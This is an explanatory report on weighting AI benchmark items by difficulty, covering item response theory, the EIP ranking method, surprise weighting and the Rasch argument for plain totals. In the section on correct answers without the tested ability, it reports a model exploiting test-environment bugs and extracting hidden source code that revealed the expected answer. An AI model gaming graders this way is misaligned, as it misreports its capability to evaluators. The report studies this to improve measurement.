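# Difficulty-weighted scoring of AI benchmarks and the reward for guessing and exploiting artifacts

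## What it means to weight benchmark items by difficulty

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. Some items are multiple-choice questions on school or university subjects. Others are software tasks that a model works through alone over many steps, running programs as it goes. On most benchmarks, a model's score is the share of items it gets right, so every item counts the same. Difficulty weighting instead gives more credit for getting harder items right.

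Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, argue for weighting items by difficulty because a plain count gives a single arithmetic fact and a multi-step calculus derivation the same credit. The objection is that few models solve the hardest items, so extra credit for them may reward lucky guesses, matches to a wrong answer key or tricks played on the grader more than skill. Weighting might also make comparisons between models noisier, since more of the score would depend on fewer items.

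### The plain average and the weighted score

Write yᵢ for a model's result on item i: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one. The usual score adds up these results and divides by the number of items. A weighted score first attaches a weight wᵢ to each item:

S = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the score between 0 and 1, and equal weights give the plain average. The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from. In difficulty weighting, w rises with the item's difficulty. One simple version sets w to one divided by the share of models that solve the item. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes this version among the methods it compares.

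Suppose a benchmark has eight easy items, each solved by 80% of models, and two hard items, each solved by 10%. If each item is weighted by the inverse of its solve rate, an easy item has a weight of 1.25 and a hard one a weight of 10, for a total of 30. A model that solves all eight easy items and neither hard one gets 80% on the plain average and 10/30, or 33%, on the weighted score. A model that solves six easy items and one hard one gets 70% on the plain average and 17.5/30, or 58%, on the weighted score. The second model ranks higher on the weighted score because of one hard item, and whether that ranking is an improvement depends on how the model got that item right.

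Equal weights do not make a benchmark neutral about difficulty, because whoever picks the items has already decided how much easy and hard ones count. In the example, a hard item has eight times the weight of an easy one. Writing eight times as many hard items and counting them all equally would give the same expected score. (It would also give a steadier one, since luck on eight different items partly cancels out, and luck on one item that counts eight times does not.)

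Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that if two models do equally well on easy questions and differ on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy questions shows a near tie, while one with more hard questions shows a clear gap. They estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 popular benchmarks, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread. In 10 of them, including the mathematics set MATH-500 and the coding test HumanEval, the items would have to move by at least a tenth of the range, on average, to be evenly spread. They defend the even spread only as a default when nobody has specified which difficulties matter.

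Some benchmark builders deliberately keep only the items that chosen models get wrong, a rule that Guo (2026) calls a failure screen in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. One such screen produced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard image classifier had misidentified. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known text benchmarks, were also filtered against the best language models of their day, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A failure screen is the most extreme form of difficulty weighting because it gives items that the chosen models solve a weight of zero and all others a weight of one. Many benchmarks that report a plain average have therefore already been weighted by difficulty through the selection of their items.

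### Estimating difficulty from model results

The simplest estimate of an item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. Anyone with a table of past results can compute it, but it depends heavily on which models are in the table. An item that half of a strong group fails is harder than one that half of a weak group fails, which is why Sun and colleagues reject the raw failure rate. A wrong answer key is a worse problem, because models that answer correctly are marked wrong and the item looks hard. In one test of 66 classifiers, Guo found that 61% of the photographs that every classifier got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

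Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from human testing, deals with the first of these problems. An IRT fit takes the table of who got what right and estimates two things together: the ability of each test-taker, as a single number, and the properties of each item. Its central object is the item response curve, which gives the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. In the common three-parameter version, which Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) describe in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, the curve is

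P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve climbs fastest. The discrimination a sets how steep the climb is, and the guessing parameter c is the chance that a test-taker of very low ability still gets the item right.

Suppose a chemistry question has four options, so that c is 0.25, and has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. Ability is measured on a scale where the average model is at 0. A very weak model, at −2, answers correctly 26% of the time, barely more often than the 25% expected from random guessing. The average model answers correctly 39% of the time, a model at 1 does so 62.5% of the time (halfway between 25% and 100%), and a model at 2 does so 86% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the models at 0 and 2 would answer correctly 53% and 72% of the time. A correct answer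 would then be much weaker evidence of which of them gave it, even though the question's difficulty is the same.

The Rasch model uses difficulty alone and assumes that all items discriminate equally well. The 2PL model adds discrimination, and the 3PL model also adds guessing. Which model fits best depends on the data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, treating safe responses as correct answers. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption on all eight. Adding the guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, by the more lenient of two criteria. This is unsurprising, since the models wrote free-form replies instead of choosing from a list of options.

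These fits need many test-takers, but relatively few AI models are available. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other, or 68% when the researchers added a statistical penalty on extreme values. Difficulty alone seems easier to estimate. Sun and colleagues used a Rasch-type model with 12 language models of very different sizes on their non-agentic benchmarks, and the estimates stayed stable when they left one model out.

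Fitting an IRT model does not solve the problem of wrong answer keys. When strong models systematically miss the official answer, a 2PL or 3PL fit has to attribute the pattern to difficulty or discrimination, as Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. A faulty item can therefore get a very high difficulty estimate.

### Estimating difficulty from people

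Difficulty can instead be estimated by asking people how hard each item is, or by timing their answers. Models' failures on an item with a wrong answer key then don't raise its estimated difficulty. But people and models do not find the same items hard. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study built on Indian financial regulations, annotators labelled 406 items easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. Formulas can also give inaccurate estimates of difficulty. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports both plain mean accuracy and accuracy weighted by estimated difficulty. Its difficulty estimates agreed only moderately with the models' results (the rank correlation had an absolute value of about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

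Human and model error rates are loosely correlated. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), most models did better on items that more of the human solvers got right. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human attempts had missed, and the researchers' manual review of those items found no single cause. A scheme that gives more weight to items people find hard would give this model extra credit for puzzles it usually solves.

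Completion time is the most studied human measure of difficulty. METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, pays professionals to attempt tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. The examples in Kwa and colleagues' paper range from picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes three seconds, to speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors, which takes eight hours. For each AI model, they fit a curve of the same general shape as in IRT, with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% success rate. Human time predicted models' failures well in their data. The average success rate fell steadily as tasks got longer, and a line fitted to this trend accounted for about 83% of the variation.

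Completion time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. On a set of METR's internal software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task's length depends on who does it. Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

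### Correct answers without the tested ability

There are at least three ways a model can get credit for an item without having the ability the item is meant to test, and difficulty weighting affects them differently.

A lucky guess is the simplest way to get an item right without being able to solve it. A blind guess earns, on average, a quarter of the item's weight when there are four options and half when there are two. It earns next to nothing on an item that asks for an exact number or a working program. Running the model again on the same item will often expose a lucky guess, because luck does not repeat reliably. Exam designers have also tried to cancel the gain from guessing with formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer.

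A faulty answer key rewards the wrong answer every time. One item that Land and Bikel found asks about business etiquette in Japan, and its reference answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. A model that picks the sensible alternative loses the point. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which was built to judge other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the items that Land and Bikel's method flagged as mislabelled, against 38% for comparable models. It may have seen overlapping data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone don't show which. A grader that accepts incomplete work is a similar fault, since an agent may pass without having tried to get around it.

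An exploit is a success that a model obtains by getting around the task. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it as cheating whenever the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task had ruled out. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, apply a stricter test, calling something a violation only if the record shows a concrete bypass or misrepresentation, a deliberate choice to pursue it, and a link to the grade. They class other passes that do not reflect the intended skill as unearned. Exploits can greatly change results on long tasks. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and beyond 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it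 considered neither number a robust measurement.

### What is in dispute

The objection to difficulty weighting can be tested once it is split into separate claims. One is that weighting raises the share of a model's credit that comes from guesses, faulty answer keys and exploits. In the earlier example, a model solved six easy items and one hard one. If it guessed the hard one, the guess accounts for one-seventh of its credit (14%) on the plain average and 10/17.5 (57%) on the weighted score. If it guessed an easy item instead, weighting cuts the guess's share from 14% to 7%. In general, weighting raises the share exactly when the undeserved successes have a higher average weight than the model's other successes. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for guesses, faulty keys and exploits.

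Another claim is that weighting adds noise. In the ten-item example, the two hard items hold two-thirds of the total weight, so a model's score depends mostly on those two answers. On a real benchmark, the seriousness of this problem depends on the number of items and how uneven the weights are.

Weighting items by difficulty also changes which model ranks first. Near the top of the table that Zhang and colleagues report, GPT-4o had the higher accuracy and Gemini 1.5 Pro the higher weighted score. Further down, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model that got 20.2% of questions right, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which got 30.49%, because it got 5.5% of the hard questions right and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite got 2.4%. With success rates that low, the meaning of the higher rank depends heavily on whether the model solved or guessed the extra questions.

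Zhang and colleagues hold that hard items should earn more credit, because solving a question that defeats most models is stronger evidence of competence. Some schemes, called surprise weighting, tie the credit directly to how improbable the success was. The case for counting every item equally rests largely on simplicity and stability, which Hariri and colleagues give as reasons for using the plain average as their reference ranking. Test theory supports weighting items by information, meaning how much a result narrows down a model's ability, and provides a way to derive optimal weights for that purpose. On this view, a very hard item deserves little weight when the models under comparison are far too weak for it, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' formula makes an item most informative for models whose ability is close to its difficulty. The research group Epoch AI applies a related idea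 to whole benchmarks. Its capabilities index gives more weight to those that carry the most signal, and infers their difficulty from model results.

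## The case for giving hard items more credit

The case for difficulty weighting starts with benchmarks that have become too easy. When most models answer most items correctly, their averages crowd together near the top, and the few items that still separate them have little effect on those averages. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, reached this point in 2024. Hugging Face, the company that ran it, introduced harder tests in a post titled *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. One test used only the Level 5 problems, the hardest, from the mathematics set MATH. Another was MuSR, a set of thousand-word puzzles such as murder mysteries, on which few models did better than chance. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the overhaul, reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places and that the new leader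 averaged only 43 out of 100. The overhaul also changed the subjects tested, so harder questions alone may not explain moves of that size.

Easy items can also hide gaps between strong models. In 2024 LMSYS, which ranks chatbots by having people vote between their answers, compared models on ordinary prompts and on harder ones. According to The Information, a technology news site, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3 did markedly worse on the hard prompts, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were among the few that did about as well on both. A ranking based mostly on ordinary prompts would have understated how much these models differ on demanding work.

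Zhang and colleagues argue that success on hard items is stronger evidence, and a similar argument applies to easy items. If every model in a comparison can answer a question, a correct answer to it is no evidence of which model is better, yet a plain average gives such "easy wins" full credit.

Giving hard items more credit can also make a score more useful to some users. If two models both write routine emails well, a score that mostly counts routine emails does little to help a company choose between them. The company may want to know which model can find the fault in a failing database. But a call centre that handles thousands of simple questions a day might care more about rare mistakes on easy items.

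These arguments support giving more credit to items near the limit of what the strongest models can do, which are not always the hardest items. As *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out, every model may fail an item far above that limit, in which case the item does not distinguish between them.

Some benchmark builders emphasize hard items by publishing them as a separate subset. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine knowledge, takes the 400 hardest items from each of 13 tasks, or 5,200 in all. An item's difficulty is one minus the average score of 14 models, plus half of a measure of how much their scores differ, so if two items have the same average, the one on which the models' scores differ more ranks as harder. Unlike a single weighted number, a separate hard score lets readers see whether a model's lead comes from easy or hard items.

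### How Empirical Interaction Propagation works

Zhang and colleagues' Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP) is the most fully developed scheme of this kind. It scores models and questions together, using a deliberately circular definition in which a question is hard if strong models fail it and a model is strong if it solves hard questions. EIP resolves the circularity by calculating the scores repeatedly, much as Google's PageRank scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it.

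The calculation starts from a table of which models solved which questions. Zhang and colleagues first drop the questions that every model solved or every model failed, about 2% of their set. Each remaining question has a difficulty score D, and each model has a competency score C. Each set of scores adds up to 1. Each round of the calculation has two steps.

In the first step, each model's competency score flows in equal parts to the questions it failed. The new difficulty of question q is

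D(q) = α · Σ C(m)/F(m) + (1 − α)/Q

where the sum runs over the models m that failed q, F(m) is the number of questions that model m failed, and Q is the total number of questions.

In the second step, each question's new difficulty score flows in equal parts to the models that solved it. The new competency of model m is

C(m) = α · Σ D(q)/S(q) + (1 − α)/M

where the sum runs over the questions q that m solved, S(q) is the number of models that solved q, and M is the total number of models.

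The two steps repeat until the scores stop changing, which took about nine rounds on the full data. Zhang and colleagues set the damping factor α to 0.85, so 85% of the total score follows the pattern of successes and failures, and the other 15% is shared equally. The equal share stops the scores from swinging back and forth between models and questions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it leads to a single solution. The exact value of α seems to matter little, since the model rankings at 0.5 and 1 had a rank correlation of 0.99.

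Dividing a model's score by its number of failures gives more weight to a strong model's failures. GPT-4o failed 7,308 questions in the study, and Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, failed 31,967. On one question that both models and 13 others missed, GPT-4o's failure contributed 33% of the difficulty that came from failures, and Llama-3.2-1B's contributed 1.3%. A raw failure rate would count the two failures equally.

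The division by S(q) matters even more for the dispute over difficulty weighting. It splits a question's difficulty score equally among the models that solve it. If 15 models solve the question, each gets a fifteenth of the score. If only one does, it gets the full score, whether it worked out the answer or got it by luck. Solving a rarely solved question therefore earns more credit under EIP for two reasons: a question that strong models miss has a higher difficulty score, and fewer models share that score. Weighting by the inverse of the solve rate, as in the earlier ten-item example, has only the sharing effect.

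Sharing also makes a model's credit depend on which other models are in the table. If only one model solves a question and its developer adds a sister model that also solves it, the first model's credit for that question falls by about half. These effects may largely cancel out across a whole ranking. When Zhang and colleagues added an imaginary model that answered 99% of questions correctly, no other model moved by more than two places.

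### Testing EIP against people and simulated models

Zhang and colleagues applied EIP to 30 models and 35,550 questions from six public benchmarks, including MATH, HellaSwag and the multiple-choice science test GPQA. The models had between half a billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none was newer than December 2024. EIP's ranking was fairly close to the ranking by accuracy, though it placed one half-billion-parameter model above a more accurate one.

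To check the difficulty scores, 20 people judged which question was harder in each of 70 same-subject pairs. EIP agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, while ranking questions by how many models failed them agreed on 62.9%. This suggests that which models fail a question is a better indicator of its difficulty than how many fail it.

The comparison with IRT is harder to trust. The three IRT models agreed with the majority on only 50% to 53% of pairs, about chance. But when every AI model has answered every question, Rasch difficulty depends only on how many of them solved each one, so a Rasch fit should order each pair the same way as a count of failures, apart from ties. The Rasch fit agreed with the majority on 50% of pairs and the failure count on 62.9%, which suggests that the two methods handled ties differently or that the Rasch calculation stopped too early.

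Individual judges agreed with EIP much less often than the majority did. Among the ten judges whose figures the paper reports, agreement ranged from 37% to 74%. Some of this gap is expected, since individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a majority vote. Still, 70 pairs is a small sample, and two of the 20 judges co-wrote the paper.

Agreement also depended heavily on the mix of models. When Zhang and colleagues ran EIP with only the large models (above 50 billion parameters), it matched the human majority on 38.6% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for small models alone. For the large models, 58% of the questions were too easy to tell apart, so EIP had little information to use. A leaderboard that compares only frontier models on an ageing benchmark could have the same problem.

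The human study covers only part of the proposal, because people judged which question was harder but not how much extra credit it deserved. Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking of models in a simulation with five imaginary models and 100 questions (70 easy, 21 medium and 9 hard). They set the true ranking in advance and checked which scoring methods reproduced it. The models appear here in their true order.

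| Model | Easy solved (of 70) | Medium solved (of 21) | Hard solved (of 9) | Accuracy | EIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 100 |
| M2 | 70 | 11 | 4 | 85% | 95.5 |
| M4 | 46 | 15 | 0 | 61% | 59.9 |
| M5 | 47 | 14 | 0 | 61% | 58.2 |
| M3 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 60% | 56.9 |

Only EIP produced the whole order. Plain accuracy tied M1 with M2 and M4 with M5, and so did the Rasch model, since its ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers. The 2PL model put M1 ahead of M2 but ranked M4 last. A cruder form of difficulty weighting, which weights whole groups of questions by the models' average accuracy on them, put M2 ahead of M1.

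This result is weak evidence for EIP because the true ranking was built to favour hard questions. M1 and M2 both solved 85 questions, but Zhang and colleagues stipulated that M1 was better because it solved one more hard question and one fewer medium question. M4 likewise ranks above M5 because it solved one more medium question and one fewer easy one. A method that gives more credit for harder questions will tend to reproduce such a ranking. The simulation confirms that EIP does what its designers intended, but it cannot show that the preference for hard questions is right, because it has no measure of the models' ability apart from their answers.

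In the simulation, a correct answer to a hard question earned about as much credit as four medium answers or 22 easy ones. On a scale with a maximum of 100, EIP gave the easy questions an average difficulty of 18, the medium ones 73 and the hard ones 99. On average, four of the five models solved each easy question, three solved each medium one and one solved each hard one. Dividing difficulty by the number of solvers gives a credit of about 4.5 for an easy answer, 24 for a medium one and 99 for a hard one. By EIP's measure, the hard questions were only about a third more difficult than the medium ones, so most of their extra credit over the medium ones came from dividing by fewer solvers.

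M1's lead also depends on a single answer. If M1 had gotten one fewer hard question right, M2 would have matched or beaten it at every level of difficulty.

### Treating a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

EIP's weights come out of its calculation, which leaves open how much each level of difficulty ought to count. Sun and colleagues start from that question. They place each item at its difficulty z on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat the benchmark as a distribution of items along that scale. The plain average is then the average of a model's success rates at each difficulty, weighted by the number of items at that difficulty. A user may care about a different distribution, such as the mix of easy and hard tasks in their own work. Sun and colleagues call this the target distribution.

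They measure the mismatch between benchmark and target with the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. Their main theorem bounds the harm that a mismatch can do when someone compares two models:

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target| ≤ L × W

A gap is the difference between the two models' scores, and L is the fastest rate at which that difference changes with difficulty. If the difference changes by at most 5 percentage points over any tenth of the difficulty scale, L is at most 0.5. MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, has a distance of 0.164 from an even spread, so its gap can then differ from the gap under an even spread by at most 8.2 points. A model that leads by more than that under the even spread must also lead on MATH-500. CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks about reproducing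 published research, has a distance of 0.036, so under the same assumption its gap can differ by at most 1.8 points.

The bound is only as useful as the estimate of L. If one of the models fails abruptly beyond a certain difficulty, L may be so large that the bound excludes almost nothing. The bound also describes the worst case, and actual distortions may be much smaller. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reports results for 100,000 random weightings on each of several benchmarks. About half of the weightings reversed the order of the top two models on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fewer than one in 10,000 did on CNN/Daily Mail, a news summarisation test.

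Sun and colleagues use an even spread by default when nobody has specified a target, and they support this choice with a second theorem. It assumes that one model's average lead over the whole scale is fixed but that nobody knows at which difficulties the lead occurs. Any uneven target may then put little weight where the lead is. Suppose one model leads by 20 points on the easier half of the scale and ties on the harder half, for an average lead of 10 points. A target with three-quarters of its weight on the harder half shows a lead of only 5 points, while the even spread shows 10 wherever the lead occurs. Sun and colleagues prove that the even spread is the only target that never understates the average lead.

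But an even spread of difficulty is neutral only on the scale used to measure it. Sun and colleagues' scale puts each benchmark's easiest item at 0 and its hardest at 1. Spacing items evenly by human working time would produce a different mix. On Sun and colleagues' scale, one item with an extreme difficulty estimate can also push all the others towards the opposite end, making the benchmark look more lopsided than it otherwise would.

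On this measure, 10 of the 25 benchmarks lie far from an even spread. ScienceQA is the farthest, at 0.178, and the ten also include the medical exam set MedQA and the biology, chemistry and physics parts of the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. However, the measure doesn't distinguish benchmarks with too many easy items from those with too many hard ones, and evening out the latter gives easy items more weight. In Zhang and colleagues' data, HellaSwag and the school mathematics set GSM8k lean towards easy questions, while MATH leans towards hard ones.

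The theorems therefore justify matching the weights to a purpose, which doesn't always mean giving harder items more credit. If a user's questions are mostly easy, the weights should lean towards easy items. Similar reasoning applies to subjects. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) gives the example of a biology benchmark with mostly microbiology questions, on which a model that is good only at microbiology can appear broadly competent.

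Sun and colleagues also tested whether a more even spread of difficulty improves rankings. They cut each of eight mathematics benchmarks down to an evenly spread subset and compared the subset's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while cutting items at random left it almost unchanged, at 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, and three of the eight showed no gain. The experiment supports balancing difficulty more than giving hard items extra credit, since the procedure removes items from any crowded difficulty level.

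Weighting cannot make up for missing items. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty that contains no items, the benchmark may not detect the improvement, no matter how many times it is rerun. In 8 of the 25 benchmarks, the widest empty band covered at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. In AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, it covered 22%.

Their remedy, BenchFill, uses a language model to rewrite existing items until one lands near the middle of the gap, and human experts then check it. To test it, they trained three models to improve at a difficulty where a 30-problem competition set had a gap. None of the original sets showed a statistically detectable gain, but all three did after BenchFill added one item. The test favoured BenchFill because the training targeted the same band of difficulty as the new item, and that item supplied most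 of the measured gain in each case (about three-quarters in one and over nine-tenths in the other two). Even so, the result is a reason to write more items where a benchmark has few before giving extra weight to the existing ones.

### Surprise weighting

Under surprise weighting, a correct answer earns −log₂(p) bits, where p is the share of models that solve the item. An item that 15 of 30 models solve is worth 1 bit, and an item that only 1 of 30 solves is worth 4.9 bits. Each additional bit means that half as many models solved the item. This table compares surprise weighting with a plain count and with weighting by the inverse of the solve rate.

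| Models that solve the item (of 30) | Plain count | Surprise weighting (bits) | Inverse solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 30 |

Of the two difficulty-based schemes, surprise weighting gives the smaller bonus for hard items. A model earns 4.9 times as much credit for an item that only it solves as for one that half the models solve, compared with 15 times under the inverse solve rate. Surprise weighting discounts easy items more heavily, however, because credit falls to almost nothing as the solve rate approaches 100%. One item that a single model solves is worth about as much as 32 items that 27 models each solve.

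The logarithm is justified mathematically because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. A model earns 2 bits for solving two unrelated items, each solved by half the models, the same as for solving one item that a quarter of the models solve. If successes on different items are independent, the total measures how unlikely it is that a model picked at random from the field would solve every item that this model solved. In practice they are not independent, because strong models tend to solve many of the same items.

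The formula also counts surprise only when a model succeeds. Failing an item that 27 of 30 models solve is surprising and is evidence that the model is weak, but under surprise weighting the model loses only the 0.15 bits it would have earned for solving it. A model can therefore offset many basic mistakes with one rare success.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to measure how conventional language models are, but it doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a rare answer is not necessarily a good one. The researchers gave 105 models 96 short prompts, most of them asking for a one-word example of some category, and scored each answer by how rarely the other models gave it. They excluded each model's own answers from the comparison and added a small correction so that an answer nobody else gave would not get an infinite score. A benchmark that scored each model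 against the others would need a similar correction for items only one model solves. The census scores also change whenever the set of models does, so the researchers record which version of the set each score refers to.

No major public leaderboard appears to use surprise weighting. The closest example may be Kubi's Benchmark, a small leaderboard run by one person. It gives each question a point value and automatically lowers that value when every model fully solves the question. This reduces the credit for questions that no longer separate models, but a model gets no extra credit for being the only one to solve a question.

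## The case for counting every item equally

A model's plain total depends only on its own answers, so adding other models to the comparison cannot change it. It also needs no difficulty estimates. Under the Rasch model from test theory, two AI models with the same total on the same test have the same estimated ability, whichever items they solved, so a correct answer on a hard item raises the estimate no more than a correct answer on an easy one.

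### Why the total is enough under the Rasch model

The Rasch model uses difficulty alone, so the chance of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

and the chance of a wrong one is 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b)). If ability is the only thing that links a model's answers to each other, the chance of its whole set of answers is the product of these terms:

L(θ) = e^(rθ) · e^(−Σ bᵢyᵢ) / Π (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

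Here r is the number of correct answers and L is the likelihood. The usual estimate of ability is the value of θ that makes L largest.

The first factor contains ability, θ, and the total, r. The second factor depends on which items the model solved, but it does not contain θ, so it scales the likelihood by the same amount at every ability and cannot move the peak. The denominator includes every item on the test, solved or not, so it is the same function of θ for every model that took it. The answers therefore affect the ability estimate only through r, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic for ability.

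Suppose a test has three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 2. One model solves the first two, and another solves the first and third. The likelihood is highest at the ability where the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, which is 2 for both models. At an ability of 1.24, the chances of solving the three items are 0.90, 0.78 and 0.32, which add up to 2. Both models therefore get an ability estimate of 1.24, although the second solved a much harder item.

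The second model's result is 7.4 times less likely than the first model's, but that ratio is the same at every ability, so it is no reason to think the second model stronger. A model of ability 2 is 4.2 times as likely as a model of ability 0 to solve the hardest item (50% against 12%), so solving it is good evidence of strength, as Zhang and colleagues argue. But the model of ability 0 is 4.2 times as likely to miss the middle item (50% against 12%), and the second model missed it. The two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, but difficulty weighting counts the first and largely ignores the second.

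Linacre (2002), in *The Eternal Question about Raw Score*, discusses an extreme version, in which one person solves only the 25 hardest items of a 50-item test and another solves only the 25 easiest. The Rasch model gives them the same ability estimate, though a check of model fit would flag the first person's answers as very odd. In Linacre's examples, a person who fails all the easy items on a driving test should fail, but an Einstein who makes a mess of simple arithmetic should probably pass.

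### What the Rasch result assumes

The result holds only if every item discriminates equally well, no AI model gains from guessing, and a single ability accounts for success on all the items. If discrimination varies, as in the 2PL model, the likelihood depends on which items an AI model solved, and the best score gives more weight to items that discriminate better. If guessing is possible, as in the 3PL model, a correct answer to a very hard item is weaker evidence of ability than the Rasch model implies. All the AI models must also have taken the same items, since a total of 25 on an easy test indicates less ability than the same total on a hard one.

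Conversely, Wright (1989), in *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Counting Right Answers*, derived the Rasch model from the requirement that the total score hold all the information about ability. Anyone who treats a plain total as a complete summary of ability is therefore assuming something close to the Rasch model. That assumption looks doubtful for AI benchmarks, given how widely item discrimination varied in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data.

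A total score can support a ranking without capturing everything the answers show about ability. Zwitser and Maris (2016), in *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, propose a weaker condition, ordinal sufficiency, which requires a higher total to be evidence of higher ability whichever items produced it. This allows items to differ somewhat in how well they separate strong from weak test-takers. The condition fails if one item does this better than two others combined, because someone who solved only that item could be stronger than someone who solved only the other two. Zwitser and Maris also argue for checking the condition on grounds of fairness, since people who are given only a total should be able to trust that their full set of answers would have led to the same conclusion.

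### Older research on item weights

Psychologists studied item weights for decades before AI benchmarks existed. Wang and Stanley reviewed this research in 1970 and concluded that weighting individual items usually improved a test too little to justify the work.

The best-known theoretical argument is Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976). Wainer asked how much accuracy is lost when several measurements, such as test scores, are weighted equally to predict an outcome, such as college grades. The proof assumes that the measurements are uncorrelated, all variables are on a common scale, and the ideal weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing each ideal weight with 0.5 then reduces the explained variance by, on average, less than k/96 of the outcome's variance, where k is the number of measurements. With three measurements, that is about 3%.

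The proof contains a mistake. The average squared error of a weight spread evenly over that range is 1/48, so the loss with three measurements is about 6%. Laughlin published a correction in 1978, and Rozeboom's *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (1979) pointed out a more serious problem. Uncorrelated measurements with weights spread this way, averaging 0.5, each explain on average more than a quarter of the outcome's variance, so four of them would explain more than all of it. The theorem's conditions can therefore hold for at most three measurements, so it doesn't apply to any real benchmark.

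Wainer's other argument applies better to benchmarks. Weights estimated from data fit some of the noise in those data and do worse on new data. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated. The risk is greater when there are few test-takers, as with AI benchmarks. Wainer also quotes the psychologist Bert Green, who observed that test makers had been adding up item scores since the Army Alpha, the US Army's test for recruits in the First World War. According to Green, most attempts at weighting items showed "relatively little improvement over simple scoring."

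Researchers still disagree about how far to trust equal weights in prediction. *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, a 2004 simulation study by Dana and Dawes, favoured simple weights in almost every situation social scientists are likely to meet. *Simpler Isn't Better* reports newer simulations, designed to be more realistic, in which ordinary regression weights predicted better.

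### Why weighted and plain totals usually agree

Rozeboom derived an approximate formula for how closely a weighted total follows the plain one:

ρ² ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two totals across test-takers, and v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Alpha (α) is a common measure of a test's reliability. It rises towards 1 as the items correlate more strongly with each other and as the test gets longer. On a test of one ability, every item reflects that ability plus some luck of its own. On a long test the luck mostly averages out under almost any weights, so both totals track ability.

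The ten-item example from the start of the report had weights of 1.25 for easy items and 10 for hard ones, so v is about 1.17. If the items are moderately consistent, with an average covariance between two items that is a fifth of the average item variance, the formula gives a correlation between the weighted and plain totals of 0.85 on ten items, 0.97 on 100 items with the same mix, and 0.99 on 500.

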